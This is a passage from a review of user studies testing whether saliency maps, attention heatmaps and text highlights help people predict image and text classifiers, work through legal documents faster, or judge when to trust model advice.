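This help is useful to someone who wants to catch mistakes, because the similar images would also be available in real use. It is weaker evidence that examples explain the network. Everyone in the experiment had already seen a definition and three random pictures of the predicted class before each question, so any gain came from choosing similar pictures. Having an unrelated network pick the images would test whether it matters that ResNet-34's own activations determined the choice, just as the conspicuous-object map served as a control for the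 heatmaps.

In *CX-ToM*, Akula and Zhu's participants saw no explanations during the test, so the explanations could not directly reveal the answers. But people given the alternatives had studied more material beforehand than people given heatmaps. A counterfactual explanation includes a second photograph and its class, and a concept-based explanation needs pictures to show what the concepts are. No group received the additional photographs without the explanations.

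### When the control group sees just as many images

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues gave every group the same number of images. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal built from blocks and trained a network to tell them apart. Because they controlled every detail of the pictures, they knew that the network relied mainly on the position of the legs, less on the animal's colour, and still less on the shape of the blocks. Background and posture had no consistent influence. Participants had to say whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the network.

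Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, recruited 240 people, and kept 192 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task. The control group saw 50 pictures in columns, sorted by the network's confidence in its prediction for each animal. A second group saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed until the network's output flipped. A third saw concepts that a program had found in the network's activations, each illustrated by example pictures with the relevant regions highlighted.

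The control group was right 80.8% of the time, the counterfactual group 84.5%, and the concept group 32.2%, when guessing would give 50%. The difference between the counterfactual and control groups was not significant overall. Counterfactuals helped people identify the role of the legs (100% against 86%) and of colour (82% against 59%). But they also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this to mean the background mattered, so accuracy there fell from 96% to 79%.

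The concepts failed in large part because of how they were displayed. An animal's colour, its shape and the form of its blocks all occupy the same place in the picture, so highlighting the animal can't show which of them matters. The concepts also had no names and correlated only weakly with the network's output. In TCAV, users supply the concept, so they don't have to guess what it is. Concepts that viewers have to work out from highlighted regions have much the same weakness as heatmaps.

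Highlighted regions can help people learn when they show the difference between two named classes. *SCOUT* (2020) tested this by teaching people to tell pairs of bird species apart. After a mistake, learners saw only the regions that, according to a network, distinguished the correct species from the one they had chosen. They later identified 95% of new birds without help, compared with 77% for learners who saw whole photographs and 60% for those who saw random regions. In a similar lesson in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, people scored 78.8% after counterfactuals, 74.3% after Grad-CAM and 71.1% without explanations, though the difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. These experiments measured what people learned about birds, rather than how well they could predict the network's outputs. If a network relied on a smudge in the corner of its training photographs,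 its explanations would be poor for teaching people about birds, but would help anyone who spotted the smudge predict its outputs very well.

Experiments on newer methods often require even less of participants. For *ConEx* (2026), which explains a network with automatically discovered concepts, 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five sets of examples and described the concepts they recognised. For *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a new kind of heatmap, people named the object in a partly masked image and then picked the heatmap they found clearest and most accurate. Someone could do well on these tasks without being able to predict the network's answer for a new photograph.

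## Would a more faithful heatmap help people more?

One possible explanation for the weak results so far is that the heatmaps misrepresented what drove the predictions. Researchers still disagree about how well attention weights reflect this, and other saliency maps have similar problems. If a map directs viewers to the wrong part of a picture, they are likely to learn little, and a more faithful map should help them. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, call this a fundamental assumption of much of the field. On this view, people should become more confident in a model's predictions when a map shows it using relevant features, and less confident when the map shows it using noise.

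The argument assumes that people do better at a task when they know what information a model used. Developers rarely check this. They compare maps by automatic faithfulness scores and treat a higher score as progress. A few experiments have tested the assumption by varying or measuring the quality of the maps. These experiments used other saliency maps or artificial highlights instead of attention weights, but the assumption is the same for attention heatmaps.

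### Moving the highlight off target

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, controlled the heatmap's quality exactly. They showed 200 people curves of 200 points and asked them to predict whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. Each curve was a random walk with a 30-point-wide peak (class A) or valley (class B) added somewhere along it. The random walk made bumps of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find without help. A heatmap marked its location. The location was unrelated to the class, so viewers could not tell the class from the heatmap alone and had to look at the curve under the colour and work out what mattered.

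The study used a simulated AI that always followed the rule, so the researchers knew the perfect explanation and could make it less correct by a chosen amount. They slid the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true region. Each participant saw the same level of correctness in all 40 trials, 20 for practice with feedback and then 20 for testing without it.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Could name the rule |
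|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. People did significantly worse at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the 95% interval ran from a 15-point loss to a two-point gain. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference, and the data rule out a further loss of ten points or more.

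Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%. That is possible, but accuracy can't fall much below 50%, so a steady decline would also level off there. Most people in the two lowest groups were probably guessing, because the standard deviation in those groups was only slightly more than the 11 points or so expected if each person had flipped a coin 20 times.

The average score for fully correct heatmaps conceals large differences between people. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right. If the other 28 were guessing, the 23 must have averaged about 92%. So after the same practice, a perfect map was enough for some people and apparently useless to others. Even among the 23, only 12 could say what the AI was detecting.

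The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether a map that is 55% correct is worse than no map. The highlight was off target in both practice and test, so people may have failed to learn the rule, or learned it and then applied it to the wrong stretch of the curve. Few people could name the rule, which suggests that many never learned it.

People's ratings of their own understanding were related to how accurately they predicted the AI only when the heatmaps were fully correct. With those heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% when the heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, a level at which hardly anyone could predict it. This is a problem for studies that use ratings to test improved maps, such as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), in which 65 graduate students saw gradient maps from networks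 trained in three ways and rated whether each map was sufficient to understand the decision and made them trust it.

### Bad maps beside good predictions

Chu and colleagues used a real network and a task that people can partly do themselves. In their experiment, 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most groups saw the network's estimate, and some of these also saw a saliency map next to it:

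- The network's own map, made with integrated gradients, mostly marked the eyes and any lines on the face.
- A map from a different network often marked the background as well. The researchers had trained this network on photographs in which the brightness of the background gave away the age.
- A random map marked blobs near the edge of the picture.

The estimates always came from the same good network, so only the maps differed.

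| Shown with the photograph | Average error | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 years | |
| Estimate | 8.4 years | |
| Estimate and the network's own map | 8.0 years | 5.37 |
| Estimate and the other network's map | 8.5 years | 5.05 |
| Estimate and a random map | 8.7 years | 4.71 |

The estimate helped, but adding any of the three maps did not significantly change accuracy. Introducing the network as a fallible teammate named Pat, with a picture of a robot, also brought the error to 8.0 years. Errors were smaller with better maps, as one would expect, but the experiment was designed to detect differences of a full year, so it could easily have missed a real effect of half a year.

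Trust, measured by how close people's guesses were to the network's estimate, didn't change significantly either, but the intervals are again wide. The network's own maps could have brought guesses up to 1.1 years closer to the estimate, and random maps could have pushed them up to 1.5 years further away.

A faithful map can't help much with this task. It can show that the network used the lines around someone's eyes, but not whether those lines suggest 45 or 55. The researchers also coloured each pixel by the absolute size of its influence, which hides whether it pushed the estimate up or down. Workers who ignored a random map chose sensibly, because the estimates they saw were as good as those shown to everyone else. One of them noted that the model had done badly at recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". More worryingly, bad maps didn't significantly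 reduce trust even when the estimate was far off.

Highlighted words had somewhat clearer effects in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's answers. Some saw the four words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. The chosen words were much more faithful to the classifiers than the random ones. When the researchers cut tweets down to the four chosen words, the classifiers gave the same label as for the full tweet at least 97% of the time, compared with 72 to 77% for random words.

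For a classifier that was right 76% of the time, random highlights lowered people's self-reported trust from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful highlights left it at 2.6. Faithful highlights may have done harm when the classifier was right 97% of the time. Each participant saw about one tweet that this classifier got wrong. People changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of such cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none. These percentages are rough, with around 32 people per group, and Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous. The effect is plausible, though, because a faithful highlight on a rude-sounding word can make the label "offensive" seem justified even when it is wrong.

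### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

The largest test of real saliency maps is *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). It recruited 1,150 online workers, about 720 of whom passed the checks, to learn to predict an image classifier's output. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new photographs, and repeated this twice with fresh examples. Some groups saw a saliency map with each example they studied. Nobody saw maps of the test photographs, so the maps could not reveal the answer. Participants could look back at the examples during the test, so they did not have to rely on memory, which Hase and Bansal's students had complained about.

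The researchers define the usefulness of a map after $K$ examples as

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's output, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the same examples without them. The overall Utility combines the results after 5, 10 and 15 examples. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. Because it is a ratio, the highest possible value depends on how well people do without maps. If they are already right 75% of the time, even perfect predictions would give only 1.33.

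The study used three scenarios. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and the maps might reveal this bias. In the second, a network distinguished two families of leaves that few laypeople could tell apart, and people might learn its strategy. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and people had to predict its mistakes. A control group saw maps that marked visually conspicuous areas and were made without using the classifier.

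| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

(An asterisk marks maps that were significantly better than none.)

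These results are among the best reported for saliency maps. Averaged over the three tests, people predicted the biased network's output correctly 82% of the time with Grad-CAM and 62% without maps. On leaves, plain gradients raised accuracy from 75% to 85%. The control maps didn't help, so the benefit came from what the real maps showed about the network rather than from the added colour.

None of the maps helped with the foxes. Each group made about 630 predictions, so a gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but not one as large as the gain on huskies. The group without maps didn't improve over the three tests either. Fifteen examples may be too few for people to learn when this network makes mistakes.

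Colin and colleagues asked whether faithfulness could explain the pattern. They measured it with the Deletion score, which is how fast the network's score for its answer falls as pixels are removed in order of their importance on the map. Deletion scores did not distinguish the fox scenario from the others. Where maps did help, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful, and the overall relation between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and, if anything, negative.

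That doesn't show that faithfulness is harmful. Only 12 combinations of method and scenario come from tasks where maps helped, and the methods also differ in other ways. Grad-CAM, for example, draws a few broad patches, while plain gradients scatter fine dots over the image. Baer and colleagues object to all such comparisons because, when two methods produce maps that look different, any difference in people's performance could come from the maps' appearance. The same objection applies to *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), which compared LIME, Grad-CAM and another gradient method in an experiment with 166 people. Which method was best depended on whether it was judged by user ratings, user performance or mathematical scores. At the least, these results are a reason not to choose a map for human users by its faithfulness score alone.

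Colin and colleagues' explanation is that maps show which part of an image the network used but not what it detected there. For huskies and wolves, knowing the location is nearly enough, because once viewers see that the colour is on the background, they can easily tell snow from grass. For foxes, as for the bird's wing in the earlier example, viewers also need to know what the network detected. To test this, they used a program to estimate how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes would look to a person. The more similar the estimate, the less useful the maps were. This fits the explanation well, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the three scenarios also differ in the network and in how much people knew about the subject.

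A heatmap can also be faithful but explain something other than what the viewer wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and points out that existing scores mostly test answers to the first kind of question. Someone trying to predict when a network will confuse two kinds of fox needs an answer to the second kind.

### A map designed to give the answer

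If heatmaps failed only because current methods are imperfect, an ideal map should help people. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) used hand-written rules to draw such a map. Their 43 participants had experience with machine learning and did two tasks with networks that detect buses and trains.

In one task, participants chose the better of two networks, mostly for individual photographs. One had learned from mislabelled data and actually detected cars, vans and trucks. In the other task, they predicted whether a network's output would change after part of the image was blurred. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps, the ideal map or no map. Some had the maps only while studying 32 examples, and others also had them during the test.

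The ideal map highlighted a vehicle if the network had predicted a bus or train. Otherwise, it highlighted some other object in the first task and scattered dots in the second. When choosing between two networks for a photograph, people could always find the answer by comparing the two maps.

| Map | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, study only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
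| Grad-CAM, study only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Ideal map, study only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, study and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, study and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Ideal map, study and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for the number of comparisons, no map made a statistically significant difference. But each group had only about six people, and the published margins of error are probably too narrow because they appear to treat every answer as independent. Even within those margins, the ideal map could have raised accuracy in choosing a network by as much as 21 points or lowered it by five, so the experiment can't establish that the ideal map was useless. Still, six people with relevant experience got about a quarter of the questions wrong while looking at maps designed to reveal the answer.

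Participants' written comments afterwards are more informative. The ideal map helped people notice that one network reacted to cars. Five of the 12 people who saw it mentioned this, compared with one of six without maps and three of 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the blurring task, maps seem to have distracted people from an easier pattern, which was that blurring didn't change the network's answer if it had found no bus or train in the original photograph. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and four of the 12 with the ideal map. A gap as large as the one between five of six and three of 24 would rarely arise by chance. Im and colleagues found that people who had maps during the test mostly read each one separately, which may be why they missed patterns across the examples.

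### What the map has to be right about

Whether a map needs to be faithful depends on what the viewer wants to find out. Someone who wants to know what is in a picture needs a map that points to the right object, even if the network used something else. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which 155 participants had to say what photographs showed. They saw each photograph, sometimes blurred, with a network's label and a heatmap similar to Grad-CAM. For slightly blurred photographs, people made errors 18.2% of the time with an ordinary network's map and 9.5% with a map from a network trained to highlight what it would have highlighted in the sharp version. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the true difference could be much smaller. The second network's maps made no difference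 when the photograph was sharp, because people could see the object. They also made no difference when it was very blurred, although people still rated them more helpful.

The paper calls a map "faithful" if it resembles the one for the sharp photograph. But it acknowledges that the ordinary network's map accurately showed how that network had processed the blurred photograph. People did better with the other map because it highlighted the right parts of the photograph.

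A map that highlights the main object in a photograph, but not what the model used, can mislead someone who wants to understand the model. If the map for the husky network had highlighted the animal, it would have hidden the network's reliance on the background. People need a map that is at least roughly faithful to detect a bias like this, or to predict a model's output in an unfamiliar task like the one with the curves. But a faithful map is not enough, since more than half of those who saw perfect heatmaps of the curves still predicted poorly. It is most likely to help when the location itself reveals the rule, or when people can easily recognise what matters at that location.

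A more faithful heatmap may not help people judge whether a single answer is right, because a model can attend to the right part of the input and still answer incorrectly. The error maps by Ray, Cogswell and colleagues avoid this problem by marking likely mistakes instead of attention.

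## Do attention highlights help people work through documents?

In the experiments so far, people mostly had to predict or judge a model. Many people who use highlights at work instead want to find the important parts of a long document and finish sooner. Highlights that save time without making the work worse help these readers, even if they learn nothing about the model. Attention weights have had some of their best results on such tasks.

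### Two editors and a summariser

Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, studied editors at the information company Thomson Reuters who publish short summaries of what plaintiffs allege in new court cases, which can run from 10 to 100 pages. A neural network trained on 800,000 cases and their editor-written summaries now drafts the summaries, and the editors check and correct them. In a blind comparison, editors considered about 75% of the network's summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those written by other editors. The drafts therefore need checking, but an editor may have to go through the whole case to check a single sentence.

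The network writes a summary one word at a time and computes a new set of attention weights over the case for each word. If $a_{t,s}$ is the weight on source word $s$ while the network writes word $t$ of a summary of $T$ words, the score for the source word is the average

$$\bar{a}_s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{t,s}$$

Norkute and colleagues smoothed these scores over windows of five words, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 within each case, and displayed them as shades of blue. They shaded an index of the pages in a similar way. Because of the rescaling, some words in every case are dark blue, even if the text contained little useful information for the network. The network processes only the first 4,800 words, so all later text stays white.

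For comparison, the researchers also tried "source highlights," which don't use the network's weights. A program marked, in a single shade, the sentence or sentences in the case with wording most similar to the finished summary.

Only two editors took part, each with more than ten years' experience of the editorial tool. Both checked the same 22 summaries, 11 with attention highlights and 11 without. Each summary had highlights for only one editor, and one editor started with highlights, the other without. Three weeks later, they did the same with new cases and source highlights. A program timed them without their knowledge.

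| Median time per case | Editor 1 | Editor 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, attention highlights | 73.3 s | 83.5 s | 82.9 s |
| Round 1, no highlights | 131.7 s | 170.7 s | 148.0 s |
| Round 2, source highlights | 117.0 s | 129.5 s | 117.9 s |
| Round 2, no highlights | 72.2 s | 128.0 s | 119.5 s |

The median time saving per case was 37% with attention highlights (p = 0.0018) and practically zero with source highlights. The p-value is small because the test treats the 22 cases as the sample. It is evidence that these two editors would also be faster on other cases, but it provides little evidence about other editors.

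Editor 1 needed 72 seconds per case without highlights in the second round, which is as fast as with attention highlights in the first. Perhaps the new cases were easier, or the editor had got used to the test program. Between rounds, this editor's time without highlights changed by as much as attention highlights had changed it in the first. The editors never used both kinds of highlight in the same timed round, so the comparison between the two kinds is much weaker than the comparison of attention highlights with none.

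Nobody measured the quality of the corrected summaries, though Norkute and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers could grade them in a future study. Without such grades, it is unclear whether the editors saved part of the time by checking less. One editor, whose case had only light blue shading and no mention of injuries, felt sure that the attention highlights would have marked any injuries in the text. With source highlights, the editors said they sometimes spent extra time checking that the single marked passage was the right one.

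### Highlights with nothing to explain

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) addressed several of these problems in a larger experiment with the same network. They recruited 206 students from nine American law schools. The students read three legal complaints and answered 20 multiple-choice questions about them, such as what job the plaintiff had done or why a transfer of shares was invalid. They also said whether the plaintiff should win and explained why. The complaint and questions appeared on screen together, and there was no time limit.

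The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group had no help, one saw the network's one-sentence summary of each complaint, one saw the attention highlights, and one saw both. Students with highlights alone took an average of 941 seconds, 30% less than the 1,338 seconds for those with no help. This saved them more than two minutes per complaint. The summary alone saved no time, which is unsurprising given how detailed the questions were. Students with both were slower than those with highlights alone, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

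Accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups. An equivalence test on the highest and lowest groups ruled out a difference of half a standard deviation (about seven percentage points, or between one and two questions out of 20), but a smaller loss of accuracy is still possible. The groups also didn't differ noticeably in the students' opinions of the plaintiffs' cases, the length of their written reasons or how often they scrolled to the end of a complaint.

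The speed gain is less certain than its size suggests. Nielsen and colleagues preregistered their analyses but did not predict which group would be fastest, and they label the pairwise comparisons post hoc. A t-test on the main comparison gives p = 0.01, which would rise to 0.06 after a strict correction for the six possible pairs. But the result is in the same direction as the one from the two editors, and this study had far more participants and checked the quality of their work.

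The group that saw only the highlights is the most informative, because these students never saw the network's summary, which the heatmap explained. They can't have saved time by understanding why the network summarised the complaint as it did, so the highlights must have helped them read the complaint.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that the highlights led students to the answers, by looking at questions whose answers were in highlighted text. Students with highlights did no better on these questions than students without, and the two groups chose the same wrong answers about equally often. The researchers see this as evidence against the idea that the highlights conveyed useful information.

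This is not strong evidence that highlights don't help, however. The students could take as long as they liked and could usually tell when they had found the relevant passage, so good highlights would have made them faster rather than more accurate. A better test would check whether they answered a question sooner when its answer was highlighted. The data for this exist, because the program recorded the time of every answer. Nielsen and colleagues expect that highlights would raise accuracy if students had too little time to search the whole text.

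The experiment also lacked a group with random highlights, which would have shown whether the attention weights mattered. Coloured passages could help readers keep their place in a long text, whatever the colour is based on. The researchers also used only complaints for which two lawyers had both judged the network's summary ready to publish, 58 out of 100. The saving might be smaller, or the accuracy worse, when the network has misread the case.

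### Where readers spent their time

If highlights lead readers to the important passages, readers with highlights should spend more of their time there. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, looked for this in the same pool of students. The program recorded every second which lines of the complaint were visible on the screen, and the researchers used this to calculate the share of time each part of the text was in view. They did not track eye movements.

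Students who had only a summary and students who had a summary and highlights divided their time among the parts of each of the three complaints in nearly the same way. The cumulative share of time, counted from the top of a complaint to the bottom, never differed by more than about four percentage points between the two groups, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.3 to 0.5). Neither group's time closely followed the attention weights.

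This suggests that highlights don't make readers neglect the rest of a document, which is reassuring for lawyers. It also counts against the idea that highlights direct readers to particular passages. But a screen shows many lines at once, and a student who reads only the blue words leaves the same record as one who reads every line, apart from moving on sooner. If that happens on every screen, the total time falls while the shares of time stay the same. Eye tracking could show whether students read this way, and so could an analysis of the group with highlights alone, which was the fastest and was not part of this comparison.

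Nielsen and colleagues found a possible change in how students moved through one of the complaints, a dispute over a property company. Students with highlights stayed closer to a steady pace from beginning to end than students without them. The p-value is below 0.0001, but the test compared thousands of one-second records, and records from the same student are far from independent. The result held when the researchers left out any single student. However, it concerns only one of the three documents, and the other two had no straight-line pattern to compare. Reading order seems to depend more on the document than on the highlights.

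### Using attention to choose the evidence

Attention weights can also reduce how much people have to read by determining what they are shown. *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2021) describes a system that checks whether a news photograph belongs with its caption. In the false examples, both the photograph and the caption are real, but they come from different stories. The system uses the caption to search the web for similar images, and the photograph to search for captions and names that have appeared with it elsewhere. It then compares this evidence with the original pair.

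The system computes attention weights with the same softmax as other networks, but it assigns each weight to a whole piece of evidence, such as an image or a caption, instead of a single word. A high weight means that the system scored the item as closely related to the photograph or caption it was checking.

The researchers tested whether the items with high attention weights were also useful to people. They took 100 pairs of photographs and captions, half of them false, and recruited two groups of eight crowd workers, who were not professional fact-checkers. One group saw the four items of each type with the highest weights, and the other saw the four with the lowest. The workers then judged whether each photograph and caption belonged together, without searching for anything else.

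| Evidence shown | All pairs | False pairs | Genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention | 86.2% | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Lowest attention | 77.7% | 76.0% | 79.5% |

Accuracy was 8.5 points higher with the high-attention evidence on both false and genuine pairs. A general tendency to believe or doubt the captions can't explain a gain on both, so the workers were better at telling the two apart. If the margins in the paper are standard deviations between workers, a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.008, which is fairly strong evidence from 16 people, though they all judged the same 100 pairs.

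However, the lowest-ranked items are a weak baseline, because web searches return a lot of irrelevant material that any sensible ranking would put last. The experiment doesn't show that attention picks evidence better than the search engine's own order or a simple measure of similarity would. Also, no one saw all the evidence for the same pairs. In an earlier test by Abdelnabi and colleagues, workers who had everything the system had found were right 81.0% of the time. But those were different pairs, some of which had hardly any evidence, so the higher score with four items of each type doesn't mean that less evidence is better.

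As in the word-cloud experiment by Treviso and Martins, participants never saw a heatmap. But Treviso and Martins asked people to guess the classifier's output, while these workers had to find out whether a caption was true, so they could do better without knowing the system's verdict or how it had reached it.

### Short texts and expert readers

Highlights can save time only if there is a lot to read. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested them on much shorter texts, the abstracts of medical articles. Five medical experts each sorted 200 articles by type of study, such as systematic reviews or randomised trials, on Epistemonikos, a website that collects medical evidence. They saw the label suggested by XLNet, a transformer with an average precision and recall of 97% on test articles. The highlights showed the attention weights from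 XLNet's last layer, averaged over its heads.

After each article, the experts rated how much the highlighted words had helped them, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 1.57 to 2.58, depending on the type of article and the display. The network's stated probability for its label scored above 4 for every type of article, however the abstract was highlighted.

Both results make sense for this task. An expert can often recognise a randomised trial from a phrase or two in the abstract, so highlights save little searching. But the probability adds information the abstract doesn't contain about how far to rely on the suggested label.

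Carvallo and colleagues also compared three ways of displaying the weights: a darker background, darker text, or a longer bar under the word. The experts gave bars average ratings of 1.57 to 1.75, compared with 2.09 to 2.58 for background colour and 2.03 to 2.34 for text brightness. This goes against a common design rule, which favours bars because people can judge lengths more precisely than shades. But someone skimming an abstract doesn't need to know that one word's weight is a tenth larger than another's, and bars under every line give them more to look at.

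The experts also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Higher numbers mean more demand, effort or frustration, except in the last column, where they mean the experts thought they had done better.

| Display | Mental demand | Time pressure | Effort | Frustration | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 46.1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background colour | 37.2 | 36.5 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
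| Text brightness | 49.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

The experts found background colour the least demanding, but they were less frustrated and more satisfied with their work without highlights. Carvallo and colleagues think this may be because the experts already knew the plain version of the site. Hardly any of these differences mean much on their own, because only five people took part and the standard deviations range from about 15 to 31 points. The low ratings for the highlights are more convincing because they recur across all types of article, but all 1,000 ratings reflect the tastes of the same five people.

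The study did not measure the experts' speed or accuracy. Hase and Bansal found that ratings can be a poor guide to what an explanation achieves, so the experts' ratings could overstate or understate how much the highlights help. Highlights that experts rate 2 out of 5 might still save them a few seconds per abstract.

### Pointing to text and explaining a decision

One of the editors in the study by Norkute and colleagues recalled a summary that described an insurance case as a car accident case. The highlighted text was mostly the right text, and the editor used it to notice and correct the mistake. The heatmap worked well as a guide to what the editor should read, but it was a poor explanation of the network's decision because it showed where the network got its information, not why it reached the wrong conclusion.

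The two uses place different demands on a heatmap. To help someone judge whether an output is right, the heatmap has to look different when the output is wrong. To help someone find useful text, it needs a high value of

$$\frac{P(\text{highlighted} \mid \text{useful passage})}{P(\text{highlighted} \mid \text{other passage})}$$

and this ratio can be high for right and wrong outputs alike. The attention maps that Ray, Cogswell and colleagues tested were almost useless for predicting a model's mistakes, but they could still have guided someone to the right part of a picture. In a photograph, people rarely need such a guide. In a 40-page complaint, they do.

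A network's attention is most likely to be a good guide when the network was trained to pick out the same information the reader wants. The legal summariser was trained on summaries by editors who were looking for the plaintiffs' allegations, and the people using its highlights were looking for much the same thing. It is also a pointer-generator network, which can copy words directly from the source, using its attention weights as the probabilities of copying each one. This ties the weights to the network's output more closely than in most classifiers.

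Norkute and colleagues suggest that attention highlights worked better than source highlights partly because they represent the network's decision-making more closely. The later experiment makes this less likely to be the main reason, since the law students benefited from the highlights without seeing any decision. The two displays also marked different text. Source highlights marked only the few sentences that best matched the summary, so they couldn't help editors find what was missing from it. Attention highlights also shaded other passages in light blue, and the editors said these often contained details worth adding.

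Highlights were less successful when people had to make a legal decision. In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) used a network that predicts case outcomes and highlighted the case text by the network's attention weights. The highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of decisions in a test with 61 people. This does not prove that the highlights had no effect, but it fits the distinction between finding facts and deciding a case. Deciding a case requires working out what each fact means in law, and highlighting doesn't help with that. Highlights also didn't change the law students' opinions on who should win, although the students had found the facts faster.

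Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, argues that explanations for litigants and judges must use concepts that have a meaning in law or refer to the facts of the case. A network's internal weights do neither. He instead divides prediction into two steps. In disputes over internet domain names, one set of models first determines from the text whether each of 46 factual features is present, such as whether the domain name contains the complainant's entire trademark. Another model then predicts the outcome from these features. The explanation can show that this fact supports the claim that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, one of the things the complainant has to prove. A highlight on the same sentence would leave the reader to make that connection. Branting also notes that there are hardly any studies of what litigants need from such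 systems, so the advantage of these explanations remains unproven.

Readers who use highlights as a guide can still come to rely on them too much, and the main risk is with unhighlighted text. One editor trusted the network more because it seemed to have processed the whole case. But nothing after the first 4,800 words could be highlighted, so an unhighlighted page in a long case might contain nothing relevant, or the network might never have processed it.

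## Do highlights lead people to trust right answers and doubt wrong ones?

In most experiments on this question, highlights don't clearly help people decide when to follow a model's advice, such as "this story is fake". To help, they would have to lead people to reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice. More often, they make people generally more or less willing to follow the model. The main exception is visual search, where people can look at the marked spot and see for themselves whether the model has found something.

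### Attention heatmaps on news stories

*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested heatmaps of real attention weights. Participants went through a queue of headlines with related articles until they had shared 12 stories they believed. They could also report a story as fake or skip it. Half the stories were fake. Four classifiers together advised participants, and the researchers arranged the queue so that this advice was right 75% of the time.

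One group saw headlines and articles with words coloured by the attention weights of two of the classifiers, both recurrent networks. The researchers removed the smallest weights to make the heatmaps easier to read. Another group saw scores for each article and its source, plus the three most important sentences in each article. A third group saw everything the first two saw, and a fourth saw only the advice and its confidence. The study had 201 participants, including a group that had no AI.

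| Explanation | People's estimate of the AI's accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Correct predictions of its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | about 70% | in between |
| Attention heatmap | 45.6% | 51% | 54.7% |
| Article and source scores | 58.7% | about 70% | in between |
| All of these | 50.4% | about 70% | 62.2% |

Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps helped people avoid trusting a model whose logic was poor. But the advice was 75% accurate in every group. All the groups underestimated its accuracy, and the group with attention heatmaps underestimated it the most.

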